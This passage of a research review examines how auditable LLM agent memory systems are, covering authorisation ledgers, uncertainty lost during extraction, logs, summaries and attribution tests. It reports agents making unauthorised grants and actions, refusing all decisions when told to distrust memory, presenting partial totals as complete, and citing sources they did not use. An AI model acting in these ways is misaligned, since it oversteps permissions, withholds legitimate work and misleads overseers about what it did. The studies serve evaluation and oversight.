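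Chen and colleagues then added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which dialogue shows this. Fixed rules check the ledger before any consequential action, and the system can consult the original conversation for anything the ledger missed. Unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% with a DeepSeek model and from 44% to 8% with a Qwen model, both using memory from LangMem.

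They also compared the ledger with a version that had the same authorisation rules and the original dialogue but no ledger. This almost directly tests whether the structured record adds anything to the checking. Using memory from MemOS, the DeepSeek agent acted on an accepted proposal and asked about the matching ignored one in 44% of pairs with the ledger, against 27% without it. The difference was not significant for Qwen. The ledger therefore seems to add something to the rules and dialogue for some models.

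### How doubt disappears

Memory systems tend to drop the uncertainty in what people say. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave Mem0 and LangMem a casual remark that someone called Alice had been promoted. In every trial, both systems turned it into a confident statement that she was an administrator. A store that kept messages word for word preserved the remark.

An agent that controlled access then had to decide what Alice could do. Her true clearance was "viewer", the lowest in the test. When the memory was a flat statement that she was an administrator, all five models made unauthorised grants in 81% of trials. Falsely attributing the claim to the "system of record" produced the same rate. With the wording "probably", the rate was zero for the two Claude models and 24–40% for the other three. "Reportedly" hardly helped, since four of the five models treated it exactly like a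 flat statement.

An agent can wrongly grant requests even without an attacker. Kwon also tested conversations in which Alice had been an administrator but had lost that clearance in a session the memory system never received. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0's memory and 75% with LangMem's.

Two of the models ignored a passive label such as "unverified", making unauthorised grants 77% of the time with or without it in one test. Kwon concludes that agents in general ignore such labels, which is too strong for the other models. With memories from Mem0, the label reduced unauthorised grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model, which is still far too high for access control. An explicit instruction to distrust the memory stopped the unauthorised grants entirely, but the agent then refused to decide anything, even when the memory was correct.

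These results seem to conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues, whose labels worked very well. One likely reason is that most of the models Kwon tested are older. Even with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions in AuthMem-Bench, while the other six models took less than 2%. The labels also differ in meaning. "Unverified" means the memory is in doubt and the agent must decide what to do about it, whereas "unendorsed" is part of a policy on what a memory may be used for.

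A label helps an auditor even if the agent ignores it. If the store marks Alice's promotion as hearsay, the auditor can see that the agent acted despite a warning. Neither of them can see any doubt if the store contains only "Alice's clearance is admin".

NeuSymMS falls somewhere in between. Suppose the user writes, "I'll probably end up at Google", and the extractor returns *user works_at Google* with a confidence of 0.4. The new fact passes the filter, retires the stored fact that she works at Meta, and goes into the prompt as a statement that she works at Google. The prompt leaves out the confidence score, but an auditor with access to the database can see it.

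Two of Kwon's remedies reduced wrong grants. Telling the extractor to preserve the speaker's uncertainty cut them from 45% to 10%, without making the agent hesitate over confidently stated facts. Giving the agent a reliable staff directory to compare with its memory eliminated them in the three models tested. Neither remedy depends on lifecycle rules. All the scenarios were artificial, so they show what can happen but not how often.

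A second paper, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), tested whether the format of a note affects how well its uncertainty survives. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two ways. One put the source and degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, so a claim about a patient's penicillin allergy was followed by "(per the patient's adult son; not confirmed)". The other put the same information in labelled fields, with a SOURCE field that named the adult son and a CERTAINTY field that read "reported, not confirmed against records".

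A model then compressed each note together with seven unrelated ones into a total of 25 or 12 words. Another model reader, given only the compressed text, judged whether it stated the claim as fact, qualified it, or left it out.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification survived from labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Qualification survived from brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
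| Difference in percentage points | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| Claims that favoured fields / brackets | 37 / 2 | 30 / 8 |

Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running them on Haiku, and found a difference of 15.6 points. This makes the effect more credible than most results from a single small study. (An earlier version with ten claims had found almost nothing.)

Both models come from one company, and Kwon claims the effect only for very tight word limits. Even with labelled fields, Haiku lost the qualification more than two-thirds of the time. Fields did not do detectably better than plain sentences such as "This came from the patient's adult son", and they did worse on some claims with conflicting sources. In one example, a client relationship was in Helsinki according to the sales team and in Berlin according to the account plan, and a single source field had to hold both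 sources.

A database doesn't shorten a filled column to 12 words, so a rule-governed store should preserve a qualification better than these percentages suggest. Getting the right value into the column is harder. Kwon points out that a program can easily check whether a certainty field is present, but will often miss a rumour that the model has marked as "asserted". This is worse than an empty field because the rumour is then recorded as reliable.

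### Reading the source beside the fact

The best argument for NeuSymMS is that it keeps the source text next to each fact. Anyone who sees *user lives_in Mountain View* beside "I just started a new job at Google in Mountain View" can quickly spot the mistake. A summary such as "She lives in Mountain View and works at Google" can't be checked this way unless it links to its sources. If the source field reliably contains the whole message, this is an advantage over any memory that discards its evidence. Log retrieval has the same advantage, since its memories are the messages.

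The defence works when one message contains all the evidence, but it fails for the memory about Tim's violin, which the displayed passages seemed to support. It also misleads when a memory is true but its citation is incomplete, a case Liu and Zhao found to be common.

Somebody also has to check the stored fact against its source, but users may not know what there is to check because they rarely ask the system to save memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates in real ChatGPT accounts and found that 95.36% were automatic.

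The data that 65 ChatGPT users donated for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) contained about 2,050 memories, or about 32 per user. If checking each memory took 30 seconds, a user could check all of hers in roughly a quarter of an hour. A company's staff would need more than 260,000 hours to do the same for a million users. Many memories would take longer to check because their cited passages aren't enough, so the checker would have to search the conversation.

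Sampling would be much faster for an auditor who wants to know how reliable the system is overall. She could read a random sample of 400 facts in three or four hours at the same speed, and if a fifth of all the facts were unsupported, her estimate would normally be within four percentage points of the true figure. But she can't learn from a sample whether one particular fact, such as the user's home address, is right.

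Automatic checks can add many model calls. NeuSymMS makes one call to extract up to ten facts per turn, so checking each fact separately could add ten more. More detailed checks can also perform worse. When Liu and Zhao had Qwen score each obligation separately, it used 2.2 times as much text as an overall judgement and caught 29.1% of unsupported connections, compared with 60.8% for the overall judgement. In another test, they asked the checkers to verify four extra statements, all known to be true, along with each supported memory. Gemma then accepted 2.6% of the supported memories, down from 93.3%, and Llama accepted 35.5%, down from 97.4%.

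Rejecting a correct memory does as much harm as storing a distorted one, at least on questions that depend on it. In Liu and Zhao's tests, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate of later answers by 84–93 percentage points, depending on the model, and removing the correct memory raised it by 93–99 points.

Checking only when a mistake would have serious consequences takes less work. Rules could help here because the engine can detect when it is about to retire a long-term fact. It could then have the agent ask, "Have you moved to Mountain View?" That question would have saved the Menlo Park entry. Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea at a later stage, checking arrangements only before the agent does something consequential.

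A tidy record may also make people less inclined to check it. The closest evidence is *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. Answers came with no citations, one or five, and for some participants the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

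People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though they trusted relevant links more than random ones. They checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and checking meant just hovering over a citation number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, they trusted those answers no more than answers without citations.

The result may not apply to auditors, because the participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake and an auditor's job is to be suspicious. It also concerns chatbot answers, not stored memories. No one has yet tested whether an auditor would examine a neat row with a confidence score, a source field and a rule name less critically than the original chat message.

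## What logs, embedding indexes and summaries leave for an auditor

Log retrieval keeps the original chat messages, so an auditor never has to check a stored fact against its source. This matters for the last premise in the argument for rules, that log retrieval, summary memory and model-managed fact stores are all harder to audit than a rule-governed store. NeuSymMS would need extra records before anyone could trace every change in it, so a fair comparison should allow the alternatives sensible extra records too.

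### The log and the view computed from it

A complete log holds at least as much information about what the user said as a rule-governed store does. Database engineers would call the store a view, meaning a table computed from other data. Replaying saved records can rebuild the store, but an auditor can't recover the original messages from it, because many different sentences could have produced *user works_at Google*.

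The log can also be quick to search if it has dates, speaker names and a decent search tool. An auditor who wants to know where the user works can search for "work", "job", "Meta" and "Google", sort the results by date, and find the March and June messages in about a minute. She can also read their exact wording, which would have exposed the mistake about the user's home in Mountain View.

But no entry in the log marks which value is current. This hardly matters with two messages. Suppose the user mentions employers in 60 messages over a year, including an interview at Apple, several jokes about quitting and her sister's new job. The auditor has to interpret all of them, and a second auditor may reach a different conclusion.

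Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, give a compact example: "We tried Postgres but latency was too high, so we switched to Redis". A search for the team's database finds both names, and whoever reads the sentence has to work out which one the team uses. Their own product, xmemory, stores Redis with the status "active" and Postgres as a separate entry with the status "rejected". They also point out that absence is hard to establish by search. To confirm that a team never settled on a timeout, someone has to check the whole history, while a ranked search returns only the likeliest passages. A structured store can have a field for the timeout and mark it as unknown. (An empty field is weaker evidence, because the extractor may simply have missed the value.)

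A status field also records which value the system treated as true. If the store listed Google as active on 10 June, the auditor knows the agent had that value available that day. An agent that searches its log has no fixed value, because the model reinterprets the messages for every answer and could use Meta at noon and Google an hour later. The auditor then needs a record of the passages each search returned. This takes little storage, since a list of message numbers is enough.

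### What agent logs leave out

Real logs are often incomplete. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and concluded that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence. How much evidence is enough depends on the question being asked, not on the log's size.

They found that existing tools record the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls fairly well. Fewer tools record the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions that applied to an action, and coverage of exchanges between agents is patchy. Suppose a calendar agent passes the user's old work address to an expenses agent, which then sends a claim to Meta. If each agent logs only its own calls, the auditor may have no evidence connecting the two logs, even if both are detailed.

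Some tools, such as Watson, try to fill such gaps afterwards by reconstructing an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction is a guess, although it may look like part of the record. Different analysts or models may also divide the same log into different labelled steps. Because agent logs are long, many tools filter them first, and later analysis can't find a decisive entry if the filter has removed it.

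These are good reasons to distrust a log, but most of them also apply to a rule-governed store. If the event log omits who was speaking, the facts extracted from it can't supply the name. Wang and colleagues note that a link back to the log doesn't make a fact faithful to it. A rule-governed store can add a record of which rules fired and why, but that record is itself a log. The survey covers records of what agents do and does not compare kinds of memory, so it supports better logging more than lifecycle rules.

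### How a search ranks passages

An embedding index contains stored texts and the vectors used to rank them. An auditor who only wants to know what the memory holds can read the texts and ignore the vectors. The ranking matters when she wants to know why a passage did or did not reach the model.

Keyword search is a useful comparison, because its rankings are easy to explain. The usual formula, BM25, gives a passage *D* a score for a query *Q* by adding up a contribution from each word *w* in the query:

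score(*D*, *Q*) = Σ IDF(*w*) · *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*/*L*ₐ))

Here *f* is the number of times the word *w* occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length, *L*ₐ is the average passage length, and *k* and *b* are fixed settings. IDF(*w*) is higher for rarer words. If *n* of the *N* passages contain the word, a common version is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)).

Suppose a log has 1,000 messages, of which 100 contain "work" and 10 contain "Meta". In July the user asks, "Do I still work at Meta?", and the search ignores the common words. If both messages below are of average length, a word that occurs once contributes exactly its IDF.

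| Passage | "work" | "Meta" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: "I work at Meta" | 2.30 | 4.56 | 6.86 |
| June: "I now work at Google" | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The auditor can trace the March message's top rank to the rare word "Meta". She can also see that the word's rarity has nothing to do with where the user works now, so even a completely explainable ranking can put an outdated passage first.

An embedding index would give each passage a single similarity score. With vectors of 384 numbers, a common size for a small embedding model, an engineer can split that score into 384 products, but none of them corresponds to a word or an idea. The auditor can still test the ranking by deleting "Meta" from the March message, computing a new vector and checking whether the passage drops. A drop would show that the word matters, but not why. She can run this test only while she has the same embedding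 model.

For most audits, the system would only need to log which passages the search returned. The auditor would then know that the model received the March message, even if nobody could fully explain its rank in the results. Rule-governed stores avoid the problem of unexplained ranking only while they are small enough to need no search. Fortunate Recall, for example, has a language model choose 20 candidates before its formulas run.

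### Logged queries over a preserved archive

Lacasse, Hatier and Baker (2026), in *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)*, describe a memory that keeps the whole log and retrieves from it without embeddings. The conversations stay in plain text files. A database holds one row for each segment of conversation, with the time, the people mentioned, a short summary, concept labels and a rating of the emotional tone. A question goes through four steps:

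1. The agent's model works out what kind of question it is, such as one about dates, themes or feelings.
2. The model sends a request that gives a weight to each of these, and a component called the QueryProfiler turns it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model can also write SQL itself.
3. The database runs the query, with no model involved.
4. The model reads the results and either answers or tries another query, up to fifteen times.

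The system logs every call. An auditor investigating an answer about the user's employer could read the query's conditions in the log and run the query again. If it covered only March to May, that date range would explain much better than a similarity score why the query missed Google.

Rerunning the query gives the same result only if the database is unchanged. MOSS adds rows as the conversation continues, so the auditor would need a copy from the day in question, or some way to exclude later changes.

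A model also writes the SQL query, and the log doesn't record why those conditions were chosen. Models produce the summaries and concept labels that it searches, and Lacasse and colleagues report that most questions can be answered from this index alone. If the summary of the June segment leaves out the new job, a correct query can miss it. The database has 322,662 concept annotations, with no reported error rate.

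The evidence for MOSS comes from one scholar's use of it since May 2025. By June 2026, MOSS covered 110,183 conversation segments, or about 44 million tokens, and catalogued 163,494 files. Lacasse and colleagues write that a wrong answer points to a wrong query or a gap in the index, both of which they can fix. This is plausible, but they don't count the errors they traced or compare MOSS with another memory system, and they acknowledge the lack of a controlled comparison. The deployment shows that someone can work with such a memory for a year, but not how quickly or reliably an outsider could audit it.

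MOSS shows that a system can have fixed, repeatable retrieval without lifecycle rules. But it does not yet properly handle when facts are valid or how later facts replace them, which is the main weakness of logs. MOSS lists this as work in progress.

### What a summary cannot give back

A summary is easier to read than a log because it leaves things out, and this has a cost that no later model can undo. Let *X* be the conversation, *Z* a summary written from it, and *A* the answer to some later question. The mutual information I(*A*; *Z*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *A*. Petrov and colleagues apply a standard result called the data-processing inequality:

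I(*A*; *Z*) ≤ I(*A*; *X*)

The summary adds no information about *A* to the conversation, so together they contain I(*A*; *X*) of information about *A*. This total also equals I(*A*; *Z*) plus the information about *A* that the conversation adds to the summary. That addition can't be negative, so I(*A*; *Z*) can't exceed I(*A*; *X*).

For example, suppose the user's new job is equally likely to be in Mountain View or Sunnyvale and, independently, equally likely to be permanent or temporary. Her message gives both details. The summary reads, "She works in Mountain View."

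| Later question | Information in the message | Information in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is the job in? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is the job temporary? | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Anyone who has only the summary has to guess whether the job is temporary, and will be right half the time, even with a stronger model.

The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so a summary loses nothing that matters if it keeps the details that people later ask about. But the model writes the summary before anyone asks, so it has to select details without the questions. Petrov and colleagues list exact values, rejected options, negations, units and dates as details that seem minor at the time and turn out to matter.

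The inequality they use to argue for structured records also applies to those records. A triple such as *user works_at Google* is computed from the message too, and has no place for "temporary", so the log is better than both in this respect.

The inequality applies only when everything the memory holds about the answer came from the conversation. It doesn't cover questions such as what the extractor wrote in June or which rule retired the Meta entry, because a saved record of those decisions contains information that the messages lack. This is a strong reason to save such decisions, and it applies equally to a rule-governed store and to a model that edits a list.

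### A wrong total without its line items

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tests what happens when a memory keeps a conclusion but drops the evidence for it. In one problem, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a correct total of $46. A planted note gives the pens subtotal as $27, and the model gets a total of $55. A new session then starts with only a short memory of the old one and a correction that identifies the pens subtotal as wrong but doesn't give the right figure.

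The table gives the share of correct totals when the memory was most heavily compressed. The Llama figures come from 32 problems and the Grok figures from eight, each run three times.

| What the memory kept | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong total | 0% | 0% |
| The wrong total and some filler text | 0% | 0% |
| The items and prices | 99% | 100% |

As Kwon acknowledges, the zeros follow from the set-up, because nobody can recompute a total without the items. The comparison with an empty memory is more informative. Llama and Grok both declined to answer every time when the memory was empty, but when it held the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Four of the eight models compared did worse with the wrong total than with an empty memory, and the other four declined in both conditions.

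Whether the models declined to answer also depended on whether the answer format let them. When Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do, six models repeated the old total in 49–100% of cases. They never gave that total when their memory was empty.

An auditor has the same problem that arose in the second session. She can easily read "The total was $55", but she can't check the total from that statement because it leaves out the items. A rule-governed store with a row for the invoice total would be no better unless the row's source text included them.

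Among ordinary memory software, summaries did better than fact stores. When Llama both wrote the memory and answered, a running summary made with the LangChain library led to the right total in 38% of cases. This rose to 88% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summary. Mem0, a fact store, reached only 9% and still did poorly when a stronger model wrote its memories. Those memories contained an average of 38 numbers that had not appeared in the conversation, some invented and others correctly calculated, and the few that mattered were hard to pick out.

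Embedding search over the original messages did worst, at about 7%, even though those messages contained the evidence. The conversation mentioned the items once and the wrong total many times, so the four passages the search returned mostly contained the total. Searching specifically for the items barely helped. This is a weakness of log retrieval for an agent, but less of one for an auditor, who can read the whole session.

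These were mostly artificial problems with short, clearly identifiable evidence. When the list of items was too long for the memory, keeping as many as would fit created a new danger. Claude Opus 4.8 added up the surviving items and presented the result as the full total in all 96 cases. After Kwon added a line stating how many of the original items remained, Claude flagged the gap or declined to answer in 94 of the 96 cases, while Llama flagged the gap in only six.

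A fixed check worked better, catching all 456 incomplete memories. Before saving a memory, a program computed the answer from both the memory and the full source, and flagged any difference. Written rules can therefore protect free-text summaries too, at least where a program can recompute the answer.

### "Is working" and "works"

A memory can also lose information when its grammar changes slightly. Unlike "I work at Corvida", "I am working at Corvida" suggests that the job may be temporary. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements that differed only in this way and had models turn each one into a memory note.

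Tests with three models produced 381 usable pairs. In 210 of these, "is working" became "works" in the note (or another verb changed in the same way), while the matching statement stayed the same. The reverse change never occurred on its own. All 11 models tested lost the distinction in the same direction.

Storing separate facts didn't prevent this. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the writer, Mem0 flattened 49 of 128 such statements, Graphiti 47 of 95, and Letta 62 of 90. In 40 of its 47 cases, Graphiti stored the same fact as it had for the matching statement, so nobody could tell which sentence the user had written. Panthi and colleagues did not test NeuSymMS, but its *works_at* relation has no tense, so both sentences would presumably produce the same row.

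Telling the writer to preserve the tense eliminated the problem for two models but made it worse for two others, so it is not a reliable fix.

The wording affected what some models did later. In one test, a model received an old note and a request, and could either act on the note or first ask the user to confirm it. When the notes were eight months old, GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64% of those that said "works" and 40% of those that said "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap in the same direction, Kimi K2.6 showed a gap in the opposite direction, and some models always asked or always acted. The test didn't measure whether acting was a mistake, so the harm is uncertain.

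The most useful result is that records with separate fields preserved the difference between "works" and "is working" better than free text did. DeepSeek stored 120 facts once as free text and once as a record with four fields: the user's own words, a short version of the fact, the grammatical form and the date. The free text lost the "is working" form in 99 of 120 statements, and GLM-5.2 then treated the two kinds of note almost alike. It acted only on the "works" note in 23 pairs and only on the "is working" note in 19. With the records, those counts were 113 and 18. When the records left out the user's words, the field for grammatical form restored only part of the difference.

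This favours structured records, but most of the benefit came from a field that quoted the log. A badly chosen field can mislead. Graphiti has an end-date field for each fact, and when Panthi and colleagues displayed an empty one as "valid until: not set", the models became more confident that a temporary-sounding fact still held.

The main statements were synthetic. In a small sample of nearly 30 real ones, each of the three writers flattened between five and nine, a lower but still considerable rate.

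### What a well-kept summary can offer

A system that stores memory as summaries can still cite a source for each sentence, keep every old version, and save the prompt and output of each rewrite. The July entry might then read, "She works at Google (message 87, June). In March she worked at Meta (message 12)." An ordinary file-comparison tool would show when the wording changed and what it was before.

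An auditor would learn more about the change from that than from the published NeuSymMS table. It would not show why the model chose its words, whereas a saved rule trace would show the reason for a retirement. The auditor would also need to check the citations, because Liu and Zhao found many incomplete ones.

A user can read a 200-word profile in about a minute and notice an error, but she may give up on a table of 300 rows. For someone who only wants to correct what an assistant has stored about her, a good summary may be the easiest kind of memory to inspect.

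### ChatGPT's memory summary

ChatGPT's move from a list of facts to a summary is a large test of what users get in practice. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, separate items that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, often at the user's request. A year later it added the background process it calls dreaming, and in June 2026 it began to introduce a new system built on that process. Users can switch back to the older list where the option is available.

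Users can inspect part of the memory in ChatGPT's new system and trace part of its influence on answers. Lacasse and colleagues object that the system produces an opaque profile that users can neither inspect nor take elsewhere, but their claim about inspection is too strong. Users can read the memory summary, type a correction or highlight a passage to correct it, and give instructions about which topics ChatGPT should raise. A "Sources" panel below some answers lists past chats, files or emails that contributed to them. However, the summary is incomplete and, according to OpenAI, the panel may not show every factor behind an answer.

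ChatGPT's memory controls can be confusing. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but does not delete the source. In the forum post *Allow Users to Edit Chat Memory Summaries*, one user reported that no item in the summary seemed to change after they used the update field. In the thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, another user had used the old list to configure ChatGPT and found its replacement disruptive. These are only two users, but their complaints illustrate how an explicit list can help people change individual items and configure ChatGPT.

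Some plans offer a version history for saved memories. OpenAI does not list one among the controls for the summary, where it would be more useful because the summary changes without the user's involvement. In the Singapore example, if the user had cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the updated statement that she went would be false, and without the earlier wording she could not see that it had begun as a plan. A lifecycle rule could more safely expire the plan after its date, without asserting that the trip took place.

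OpenAI tests whether the system carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. It reports no test of whether a user can find out where a statement came from or when it changed.

### The change of employer under four tests

The table shows what an auditor could establish in July about the user who mentioned Meta in March and Google in June. It is based on each design as its makers describe it, with the added assumption that the log has dates and a search tool. Rules have a clear advantage over an unversioned summary and over a list that deletes old facts. Their main advantage over a good log is that they mark the current value. Both the summary and NeuSymMS may treat the Meta job as over, although the user never said she had left.

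| Kind of memory | Inspectable | Traceable | Replayable | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log retrieval | Yes, but the auditor has to find both messages and decide which is current | Yes, because each item is its own source | Yes, by ignoring everything after the chosen date | Yes, as a record of what she said |
| Embedding index of messages | The texts are readable, but the vectors are not | Yes, if each text keeps its message number | The texts are; the ranking also needs the same embedding model and index | Yes, as with the log |
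| Summary memory | Yes, if she can see the full text | Only with citations and old versions | Only with saved versions or model outputs | "Works at Google" is; "left Meta" is not |
| Model-managed fact store (Mem0, 2025) | Yes, for the current entry | Only if the system logs each change, because the Meta entry may be gone | Only with the model's saved operations | Depends on the extractor |
| Model-managed fact store (Mem0, 2026) | Yes, with both jobs listed | Both facts remain, but neither is marked as replaced | Yes, if the system keeps each addition with its date | Depends on the extractor |
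| Rule-governed fact store (NeuSymMS) | Yes, with Google active and Meta inactive | Partly: there is source text, but no message link, date of change or saved reason | Only with saved candidates, reads, clock times and rule versions | The Google job is, if extracted correctly; the end of the Meta job is the rule's assumption |

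## Whether the stored state explains what the agent did

An auditor with the full history of the user's change of employer still can't tell from it why the agent addressed the July expense claim to Meta. The agent may have copied the name from an old form in the chat or guessed it from an email address, or the system may have built the prompt from an outdated copy of the memory.

To connect a memory item with something the agent did, she has to keep four facts apart.

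| Fact | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The system stored the item | A copy or replay of the memory as it stood that day |
| The system put the item in the model's context | The saved prompt, or a list of the items that went into it |
| The model cited the item | The answer itself |
| The item changed the output | Repeated runs with and without the item |

Each row can be true without the one below it. An item can also change the output even if the model doesn't cite it. Only the bottom row is use attribution, and even a perfect record of the store covers only the top row.

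### Evidence within reach

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, tested 13 memory configurations with repeated questions about the same facts. For a sample of 300 questions, they checked whether a simple embedding search could find the session that contained the answer. The search missed the session for 21 questions and found it for 279, but the memory system had still answered 220 of those 279 wrongly. Long and colleagues conclude that when systems failed, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing. Each of the 13 configurations failed on between 193 and 246 of the 279 questions. Tests of LEDGER found a related gap between clean evidence and correct answers.

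"Retrievable" here means that a search separate from the systems under test found the right session, which doesn't show that the right sentence reached the model. The best evidence comes from the three configurations that skipped retrieval and gave the model the whole conversation so far. The models still failed on 224 to 232 of the 279 questions, even though the relevant information was in the context.

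When Long and colleagues gave the answering model, gpt-4o-mini, the relevant facts directly, it got 80–84% of the failed questions right. Most of these questions were therefore answerable, but the models had trouble picking out the facts or putting them in order. Current models would probably fail less often, since gpt-4o-mini is old and small.

Mem0 declined to answer 99.3% of questions about things the user had never mentioned. It also usually declined to answer when a question contained a false premise that the user's history contradicted, and corrected the premise in only 14.6% of cases. This bears directly on the July mistake, because a user who asks, "Which Meta office gets my expense form?" might get no correction even if the memory has Google as her employer.

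### A correction that the agent did not open

Provenance links can let an agent check a memory before relying on it, but only if the agent follows them. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether agents do this when they can't check everything.

An agent inherits six one-line memories from earlier work at a company and may open the source records of two. According to one memory, a targeted discount hurt customer retention and must not be used again. A later record withdrew that ban, but nobody updated the memory. The memory links correctly to its original source, and an agent that follows the link also receives the later record. After choosing which two memories to check, the agent must respond to a competitor's price cut, which makes the discount tempting.

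Agents checked the prohibition's source in 20.1% of episodes in the main run, and in 66.9% when the experimenter removed the prohibition from the memory's wording. Agents were therefore much less likely to check the source of a memory that read like a settled rule.

| Episodes in which the prohibition was out of date | Decisions that followed the current record |
|---|---|
| Six models, choosing both checks themselves | 34 of 150 |
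| The same models, with one check assigned to the prohibition | 145 of 150 |
| Ten other models, choosing both checks themselves | 92 of 250 |
| The same ten models, with one check assigned to the prohibition | 247 of 250 |

An auditor who looked only at the store could not have distinguished the good decisions from the bad ones, because all of these episodes had the same kind of stale memory with the same correct link. With a log of which records the agent opened, she could have distinguished almost all of them. In the main run, agents that opened the prohibition's source followed the current record in all 32 cases, while those that didn't open it followed the current record in only 2 of 118.

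The problem arose only when the limit on checks was tight. In a later experiment, agents chose the prohibition's source in 17.0% of episodes when allowed two checks and in 88.7% when allowed four. Telling agents to prioritise memories that state a limit or prohibition also worked. In a store with three such memories, this instruction raised the number of decisions that followed the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory had no measurable benefit.

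Nakayashiki made the memory stale on purpose in a tiny artificial store, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. A supersession rule could also have prevented the failure by retiring the prohibition before the agent saw it, which would have been better than a link to the correction. But the rule only works if an extractor turns the withdrawal into a fact that the rule can match.

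### Citations that do not show use

A model can cite a source that had no part in its answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this with models that answer questions from retrieved passages. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had relied on what it learned in training if it repeated the original.

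In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from training, and in the four largest models, 89–100% of those claims still carried a citation. The usual way to verify citations, an automatic check of whether the passages support each claim, was no better than chance at identifying them.

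These percentages won't carry over to agent memory, because a model can't have learned in training where a private individual works. But it can get "Meta" from an attached form and then cite a memory entry that happens to match. An auditor could test this by changing the entry to "Apple" and running the agent again. The agent used the entry if the claim now goes to Apple, and got the name from somewhere else if it still goes to Meta.

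The results of substitution can depend on how far the false value is from the true one. For one model, Abbas and colleagues found that the share of claims attributed to training rose from 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. The largest model also flagged the false value as wrong in about a quarter of its records. An agent might likewise flag an entry that says "Apple" if the user's chat is full of references to Meta.

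### Removing an item and running the agent again

Suppose the rule engine failed in June, leaving the Meta and Google entries both active and in the July prompt. The auditor recovers that prompt and runs the agent 20 times with the Meta entry and 20 times without it. The agent sends the claim to Meta in 16 of the runs with the entry and 3 of the runs without it. This is good evidence that the entry made the mistake much more likely, although the agent could sometimes make it without the entry.

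A single rerun without the entry could have misled her in either direction. At these rates, the agent would still write "Meta" about one time in seven, and the entry would appear harmless. If the agent instead wrote "Meta" half the time whether or not the entry was there, the rerun would have an even chance of producing "Google", which would make the entry appear to be the cause.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove random choice from its output, doesn't solve this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the output of hosted models still varies because of rounding and how providers group requests. Its replay tool therefore reports how often the repeated actions match the originals.

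More runs don't help if the same information is in the context twice. Suppose the memory also contains "Sends expenses to Meta's finance team". Removing either entry alone may change nothing, in which case the auditor would wrongly conclude that neither influenced the agent. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured this problem in long documents with text and images. For 41–56% of the test items whose evidence had copies elsewhere, hiding one copy made the evidence appear unnecessary, even though hiding all the copies changed the answer. The auditor therefore has to remove related entries together as well as separately.

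Removing an entry can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the entry's content. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from records of earlier tasks. In one system, which gave the agent only short written lessons, removing the lessons reduced its success on web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless characters such as "%$#&" made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. A removal test alone would have suggested that the lessons' content mattered, but the presence of a block of text seems to have been enough. A better test replaces the entry with an irrelevant one of similar length.

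Zhao and colleagues also found that agents depended much more on raw records of earlier attempts than on condensed lessons, and this held for larger models. The lessons were general advice, so a specific fact, such as an employer's name, may well influence an agent more. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that the most readable part of a memory is what guides the agent.

### When the store does explain the answer

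Two studies planted errors and followed them through later answers. One of them, *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), used memories of conversations that included images. In its illustrative example, a record labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When asked for photos of frangipani, the agent finds the record, cites it and returns the wallflower photo.

They inserted a plausible wrong value into 133 such memories, one at a time, and compared each with a control in which they only reordered the record's sentences. The agent answered wrongly in 45% of cases with the wrong value and 2% with the control. In 97% of those wrong answers, it quoted the altered record as evidence, so an auditor who followed the citation would find the faulty entry.

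She might not recognise it as faulty, because the answer and the record agree. When Jiang and colleagues used a model to diagnose its own errors, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases unless they told it the answer was incorrect. A link to the original message or photo would help much more here than a trace of the rules that processed the record.

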